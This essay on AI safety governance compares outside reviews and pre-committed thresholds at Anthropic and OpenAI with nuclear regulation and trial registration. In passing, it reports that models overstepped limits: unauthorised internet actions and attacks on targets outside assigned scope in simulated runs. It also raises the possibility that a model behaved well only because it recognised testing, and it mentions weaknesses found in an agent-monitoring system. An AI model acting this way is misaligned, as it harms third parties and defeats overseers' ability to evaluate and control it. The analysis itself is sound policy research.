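Many people who have doubts never file a formal objection. The three NRC staff who first voted to close Davis-Besse did not feel strongly enough to file one. A formal channel only works for people confident enough to use it, and someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of serious danger may not want to start a dispute she expects to lose. An organisation could learn more by recording everyone's estimate before the discussion starts, which would preserve mild doubts as well as strong ones.

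### What reviewers changed in Anthropic's risk reports

METR is the main outside reviewer of AI developers' risk reports. Its reviews of two of Anthropic's findings about Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a reviewer can find real faults in an argument and still accept its conclusion.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough. They had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

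The second review concerned the risk that the model could automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. Its key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1 per cent.

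Anthropic also checked the answers unevenly. It contacted five employees whose first answers implied more risk and asked them to clarify, but nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. This is the same habit that Ditto and Lopez studied. After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

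One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. Anthropic was expected to correct this, but the rating stayed at "very low". METR agreed with the rating only because of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

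METR avoided the NRC's mistake at Davis-Besse by using its own evidence. But some of that evidence came from months of public use, so Anthropic did not have it when it released the model. The review supports the view that the rating was correct, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

Reviewers who test a system themselves can find things missing from the company's argument. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

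MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological weapons for Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders and to use more tests run by people. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test of the relevant ability dated from May, more than three months before the model's release.

### A review that reached a higher number

METR's largest investigation at Anthropic produced a different estimate from the company's. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff.

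METR's report came out on 5 November and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR measured a speed-up of 1.9 times, whereas the company's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained the difference by saying it had included newer, unreleased models. METR needed inside access to include them.

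The two figures are close, given the uncertainty, and the difference does not show that Anthropic's was biased. Anthropic's August conclusion may also have been right at the time, because progress could have accelerated by October. But the review led some people to a different conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

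Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress depends partly on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR's best guess is about 80 per cent. If progress is exactly twice as fast, AI alone would have added 80 per cent to the old rate, raising it to 1.8 times what it was. That is just short of a doubling, but METR's range is far too wide for such a small gap to settle the question.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against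 its policy. His argument about helping rivals is plausible, but it also gives Anthropic more reason to withhold evidence when that evidence is more alarming.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

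Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in mid-October, gave the evaluators much of what Amodei had described. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. METR had much less protection in its spring review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication, but Anthropic allowed publication and removed nothing.

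METR is the only group with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was less independent. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture upset Anthropic, it could lose that other business as well as the evaluation contract, so it is in a similar position to Gujarat's auditors under the old system.

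OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they have far less access than an employee. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is studying misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

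None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

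This rule matters because employees may already be wary of talking. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But the dismissals could discourage others from helping evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds.

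| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Visits to measure pollution | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR decides, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Promised to be similar to an employee's | Unsettled when Anthropic named Accenture |
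| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo decides, but OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified |

The accord in the last row is the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC notes that the agreement did not specify who would fund these reviewers or whom they would report to. METR raises its own money, which protects its independence better than a fee from Anthropic would, but it still depends on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

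None of these evaluators can stop a release. They can influence one only by persuading the company or by publishing something that makes customers, investors or governments object.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share, and it reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the internet in August. It is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it has no power to block a release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Developers that sign it commit to having outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but they still choose the evaluators, and the code allows exceptions, including when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

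### Too few reviewers, too little time

Some critics doubt that a handful of people can review a large AI company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that METR's six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

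Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a risk report makes 40 claims, two of them seriously wrong, and the reviewers have time to check eight. If they choose at random, they have about a 36 per cent chance of checking at least one of the wrong claims. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, but the auditors could not predict which, so they had reason to be careful with all of them. A small team could have a similar effect if it chose what to examine and did not announce its choice. OpenAI's agreements make this harder because they fix the subject of each review beforehand.

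Reviews can also arrive too late. METR began its review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for months. Requiring a nine-week review before each release would slow down a developer that releases a new model every two months. Reviewers who already work inside the company could start earlier, and they could examine the methods the company uses for every model instead of starting again each time. Anthropic could also order some reviews itself. A trust that helps govern the company had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when thezvi reviewed that report.

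### Secrecy, familiarity and alarm

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, but the amount they withhold varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions, their justification, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected the conclusions. Readers who trust METR learn something from such an assessment, even though they can't see the evidence.

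That trust could weaken if reviewers grow too close to the people they review. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the economist David Beim to study its supervision of large banks, and he found that its examiners had become too deferential. Moving reviewers between companies might help but is unlikely to be enough on its own. Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but auditors there still reported false readings when the plants paid them.

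Reviewers could be biased in the other direction too. A group that raises money to study dangerous AI may attract more donors when it finds danger, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its published work doesn't suggest that it always favors the alarming answer. It agreed with two "very low" ratings for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model made them 12 times as productive, METR called this very weak evidence, although the figure would have drawn attention.

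Gujarat dealt with this problem by paying auditors for readings that matched the colleges' measurements, so they had no reason to favor high or low readings. Reviewers of AI models could face a similar test on some questions, such as how fast a company's models will improve over the next year, but their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are much harder to score.

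## Do criteria fixed in advance hold when they become costly?

A reviewer who shows that a risk is higher than the company claimed can still lose the argument over whether it is too high. A pre-committed criterion, a rule fixed before the results are known for which results will stop operation or release, can settle that argument early. Suppose the owner of the invented reactor had agreed in advance to shut down at any estimate above 1 in 10,000 a year. Its managers could still have disputed the higher of the two estimates, but they could not have argued that the limit was too strict.

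Fixing a criterion in advance removes only one of the choices that pressure can affect. Managers can still search harder for mistakes in an unwelcome estimate than in a welcome one, and they have more reason to do so when the estimate alone determines whether the plant runs.

For the rule to hold, breaking it must also cost more than obeying it. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, and dropping the promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust. While the company is small, a three-month pause would cost $50 million, so it keeps its promise. After its revenue has grown twentyfold, the same pause would cost $1 billion, and dropping the promise would be cheaper, even if the company was sincere when it made it.

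### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers had a similar problem, because they could choose their standard for success after seeing the results. A drug trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit on each of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare their main outcome before they publish.

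*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered before publication, only 2 (8 per cent) did. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, nearly the same share as before 2000.

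Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, because other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for new treatments to improve results, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. They could rule out the explanation that later trials were harder tests because they compared drugs with other effective drugs, since about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods.

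A change in what trials measured doesn't seem to explain the decline. Earlier trials also more often measured things like blood pressure or the thickness of an artery wall, which may be easier to change than the death rate. But among the listed trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

A more serious doubt is that 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. They may not have seen any results by then, but they had not publicly fixed the outcome at the start. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* also reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials, about 28 per cent, found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, the early heart trials look unusually successful and the later ones unusually unsuccessful.

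Registration also depends on somebody checking that researchers report the outcomes they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked the reported outcomes of 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the declared ones and found that only nine trials matched. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Still, the team could find the discrepancies because the registry keeps dated copies that researchers cannot replace unnoticed.

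### The limits that did not decide Davis-Besse

The NRC's guidance on licence changes already included numerical limits when it let Davis-Besse run past the deadline in 2001. The NRC would not normally accept an increase in core damage frequency of more than 1 in 100,000 a year. GAO and the NRC later disagreed about whether the plant had exceeded that limit.

GAO used the NRC's estimate of about 1 in 18,500 a year, more than five times the limit. The NRC (2004) replied that this figure was an intermediate step and would have been right only if the plant had run for a whole year. Because the plant would run for about seven weeks, the staff averaged the risk over the year and got about 1 in 200,000, within the limit. GAO found no record that the staff had used the lower figure at the time.

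The NRC was judging a temporary danger by a limit meant for lasting changes. By the same arithmetic, a one-day condition could carry 365 times the permitted rate. The staff had set the limit in advance, but not how to measure the danger against it.

The guidance also did not specify what should happen if a plant exceeded the limit. When the NRC refuses a licence change, the plant keeps operating under its old licence, so the guidance had not needed to define when a plant must close.

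The NRC applied the guidance's five safety principles just as flexibly. In November 2001 its staff found that four of them were not explicitly met. In its written evaluation of December 2002, the NRC judged that four were met and that the fifth, monitoring, was irrelevant to a decision that lasted only six weeks. It also judged that all the barriers against a release of radiation had been intact, although workers had found the cavity in one of them nine months before the evaluation. The NRC may have been trying to reconstruct what its staff knew in 2001. That could explain its verdict on the barriers, but it makes the change in the other verdicts harder to explain.

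### The procedure the NRC adopted

In 2004 GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance on when to shut a plant down, setting out the factors to consider, the weight of each and the standards for judging evidence. The NRC objected that existing rules covered the vast majority of cases. It said that in unusual cases where the rules or the information were unclear, its most senior managers would decide after consulting experts.

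That objection has some merit, because nobody in 2000 would have written a rule about acid eating through a reactor lid. But what happened at Davis-Besse could also fairly be described as senior managers consulting experts.

The NRC nevertheless wrote a procedure that year, office instruction LIC-504. A later version, NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2014), quotes GAO's recommendation but doesn't assign weights to the factors, because they are too different to combine by formula. Under this version, staff should instead record what each factor contributed to the decision. That addresses the missing records at Davis-Besse, although staff should treat the document's contents "as guidance rather than as procedural requirements".

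The 2014 version of the procedure gives several figures at which staff may question whether a plant needs immediate action, including an added core damage probability of about 5 in 100,000. The NRC's own estimate for the seven weeks at Davis-Besse was a tenth of that, so it would not have prompted anyone to act. Weerakkody reports in *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault* that, after the cavity was discovered, NRC staff put the added probability at 6 in 1,000 over a year. If the risk was constant, the share for seven weeks would be about 8 in 10,000, or 16 times the procedure's figure. Davis-Besse would have exceeded that figure, but only if the original estimate had included corrosion.

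Other parts of the procedure might have helped more. Under these, staff should consider whether several barriers are degraded and make conservative assumptions when information is inadequate. Information about the reactor lid seems to have been inadequate, since nobody had fully inspected it.

The current version, NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), warns decision-makers against seeking evidence for what they already believe and favouring the status quo. It also says that the procedure is an optional input to a shutdown order. In this version, the NRC raised its threshold for "very low risk significance" tenfold to match other guidance, so staff can now set more issues aside.

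The known uses of the procedure include these:

| Years | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | Large cracks in pipe welds at Wolf Creek, Kansas | 40 plants agreed to inspections, most by the end of 2007 |
| 2008 | Deep crack signals in welds from a retired component | Plants kept running while staff gathered more information |
| 2013 | Restart of Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | The plant restarted |
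| 2020–21 | Storm damage at Duane Arnold, Iowa | The NRC sent other plants a notice about the risks |
| 2021 | Electrical faults that can damage several safety systems | Staff found no need for new requirements |

None of these cases ended in a shutdown order, possibly because no plant needed one. A procedure can also improve a decision without closing a plant. *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Practices in Risk-Informed Evaluation of Emergent Issues* (Weerakkody and Regner, 2021) shows how staff in the Duane Arnold case used estimates for eight other plants to learn which designs were most vulnerable to a similar storm.

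The Wolf Creek case is the best comparison with Davis-Besse. Inspectors found the cracks in October 2006. The NRC wanted inspections by the end of 2007, but some owners wanted to wait until refuelling shutdowns in spring 2008. The industry calculated that the choice of date changed the chance of an accident by only about 1 in 100 million. *Wolf Creek Pressurizer Nozzle Alloy 82/182 Weld Flaws* (Evans, 2007) explains that the staff rejected that number because two curves that fitted the known cracks equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand for the larger cracks that could break a pipe.

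The staff compared five options instead. They rejected an immediate shutdown because qualified welders would have reached their radiation limits, leaving less experienced people to do the work. They also rejected the industry's schedule. Nine plants could wait until 2008 only if a new analysis showed that cracks like Wolf Creek's would cause a noticeable leak well before the pipe broke. Otherwise the plants would shut down in 2007.

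According to the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Weld Issues*, the industry produced the analysis and the NRC accepted it, so all nine plants got their delay. As at Davis-Besse, the companies that wanted more time supplied the evidence for it. But this time the NRC had stated beforehand what they had to show, and the plants would have closed if they had failed. Evans finished her memo a few weeks after the owners had made their commitments, so it is not a record from before the decision, but the NRC took far longer to explain its decision on Davis-Besse.

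### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI developers have mostly written their own criteria. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels that required increasingly strong safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

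Anthropic widened the policy's exceptions over time. In 2023 it envisioned loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

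On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the timing. The old standard may have been unrealistic, since few companies can stop a skilled employee who already has broad access, but the change would have been easier to justify a year earlier.

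Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds disclosure duties through regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of them.

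According to Firstpost, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings and wanted its decisions to be more transparent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no developer's safety pledge is worth anything. He thinks blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but not wrong.

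Anthropic named competition as a reason, so production pressure clearly influenced the rule, though this doesn't show that it influenced the risk estimates. But the company dropped the pledge in the same month that its tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for autonomous research. A rewrite of this size must have taken more than a few weeks, so that model can't be the whole explanation. But Anthropic could have seen for some time that its models were approaching the thresholds.

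Dropping the pledge may have made the estimates more honest in one respect. Staff have a strong reason to avoid finding high risk if that would stop their company's work. Tokyo Electric's engineers hid cracks when reporting them could have meant a long shutdown. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, when doing so no longer risked triggering a pause under the old rule.

Anthropic kept revising the policy after February. It lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the last effective on 26 May, which makes four versions in 13 weeks, counting February's. Some of these changes may be minor, but anyone relying on the policy has to keep checking which version applies. Dropping the pledge had no obvious effect on sales, which kept growing quickly.

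### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical on several kinds of danger. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this scheme with two thresholds, High and Critical, each requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The company described the new version as clearer and more focused on the worst dangers.

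The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI argues that its own restraint prevents less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that the clause showed none of OpenAI's safety promises were fixed.

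The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, withholding a similar one does little to prevent attacks. The reasoning is weaker where each new system adds its own danger, such as escaping its developer's control.

The clause also makes OpenAI's rule depend on its least careful competitor. If four rivals each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If every developer had a similar clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, but it decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

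### Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

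OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The company said it went ahead because these protections made the model safe enough to release. Under the 2023 framework, it could not have continued unless safeguards had lowered the model's rating, though it might also have argued then that they had.

The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls before it was sure that Astra had crossed it, so the burden of proof was on those who thought the model was below it. But the first release came only 27 days after the first warning. A finding that leads to extra protection for a product hurts a company much less than one that keeps the product off the market, so this case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept the second kind.

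The estimate also came to include the safeguards. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. If OpenAI had not specified them by August 2026, it had to write the standard while a nearly finished model was pending approval.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported on 28 September. The model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI releases the model with the filters on, so preventing such attacks depends heavily on them, but outsiders know of no limit fixed in advance on how often the filters may fail.

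### What the law makes binding

GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make some voluntary promises legally binding, but let developers set most of the thresholds.

| Law | What large developers must do | If they change their framework | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | They must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
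| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | They must publish the new text | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Signatories of the code of practice must send the new text to the EU's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

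SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to ignore its own published rule, but the developer can legally rewrite the rule first. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Nothing suggests that the law was the reason, but holding companies to their promises gives them a reason to promise less.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, but it would probably also protect much motivated reasoning, which is sincere. The $1 million fine is small too, equal to about six and a half minutes of revenue at Anthropic's October rate, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general could do more damage.

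The New York legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the final law, which is much closer to California's.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring criteria fixed in advance. Signatories agree to define which risks they will accept before they assess a model, and to go ahead with it only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it is backed by the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release. But signatories still choose their own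 criteria and are the first to judge whether a model meets them.

### Revising a rule without bending it

Developers have a good case for revising their early thresholds. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew which tests would be useful, and several of those tests later became too easy to be informative. A limit can also be too strict, and if it stops a harmless model, people have a reason to ignore the next limit. If a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may build the same dangerous systems.

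Competition was foreseeable in 2023, though. If Anthropic would pause only when it could afford to, it could have said so then, and others would have known not to rely on the promise. A company learns about a danger when it finds a better way to measure it, but learns only about its own costs when it finds that pausing has become expensive.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these led to a revision, so it helps to fix the procedure for changing a rule as well as the rule itself. Three conditions would make a convenient change harder:

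- **Notice.** The company publishes any loosening at least 60 days before it takes effect, with its reasons and the relevant test results its staff have already seen.
- **Outside consent.** Someone who gains nothing from the release has to approve the change.
- **No change while a decision is pending.** The company judges each model by the rule in force when its training began.

Tightening a rule would need none of this and could take effect at once. The 60 days are only an example, but zero is clearly too short, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day the company announced it. Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 would have failed the third condition, since Opus 4 was about to come out. The NRC's treatment of the nine plants after Wolf Creek would have come much closer to passing, because the NRC announced the condition for relaxing the deadline before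 it saw the analysis, and the owners could not relax the deadline themselves.

Large developers now release models so often that some decision is nearly always pending, so a ban on all changes during a decision would freeze a bad rule indefinitely. Under the third condition, which ties the rule to each model, a bad rule would affect only the models already in training. A developer might try to avoid this condition by calling an old model a new one, so the condition would also have to define when training begins.

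An emergency could justify a faster change, for instance if a rival released a dangerous model and a developer needed its own unreleased system to defend against it. The exception could expire after 30 days unless the outside body renewed it, so that it wouldn't become the new standard.

Outside consent is the hardest condition to meet. A nuclear licensee can't rewrite the operating limits in its licence without the NRC's approval, and the NRC normally gives the public notice of the request. No US regulator has that role for AI developers' thresholds. Anthropic's policy has required its board to approve changes after consulting the trust that helps govern the company, but both are part of the company's structure. An evaluator such as METR is more independent but could lose its access if it refused a change. Even a regulator with full legal power may agree too easily, as the NRC did when it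 accepted FirstEnergy's offer within a day.
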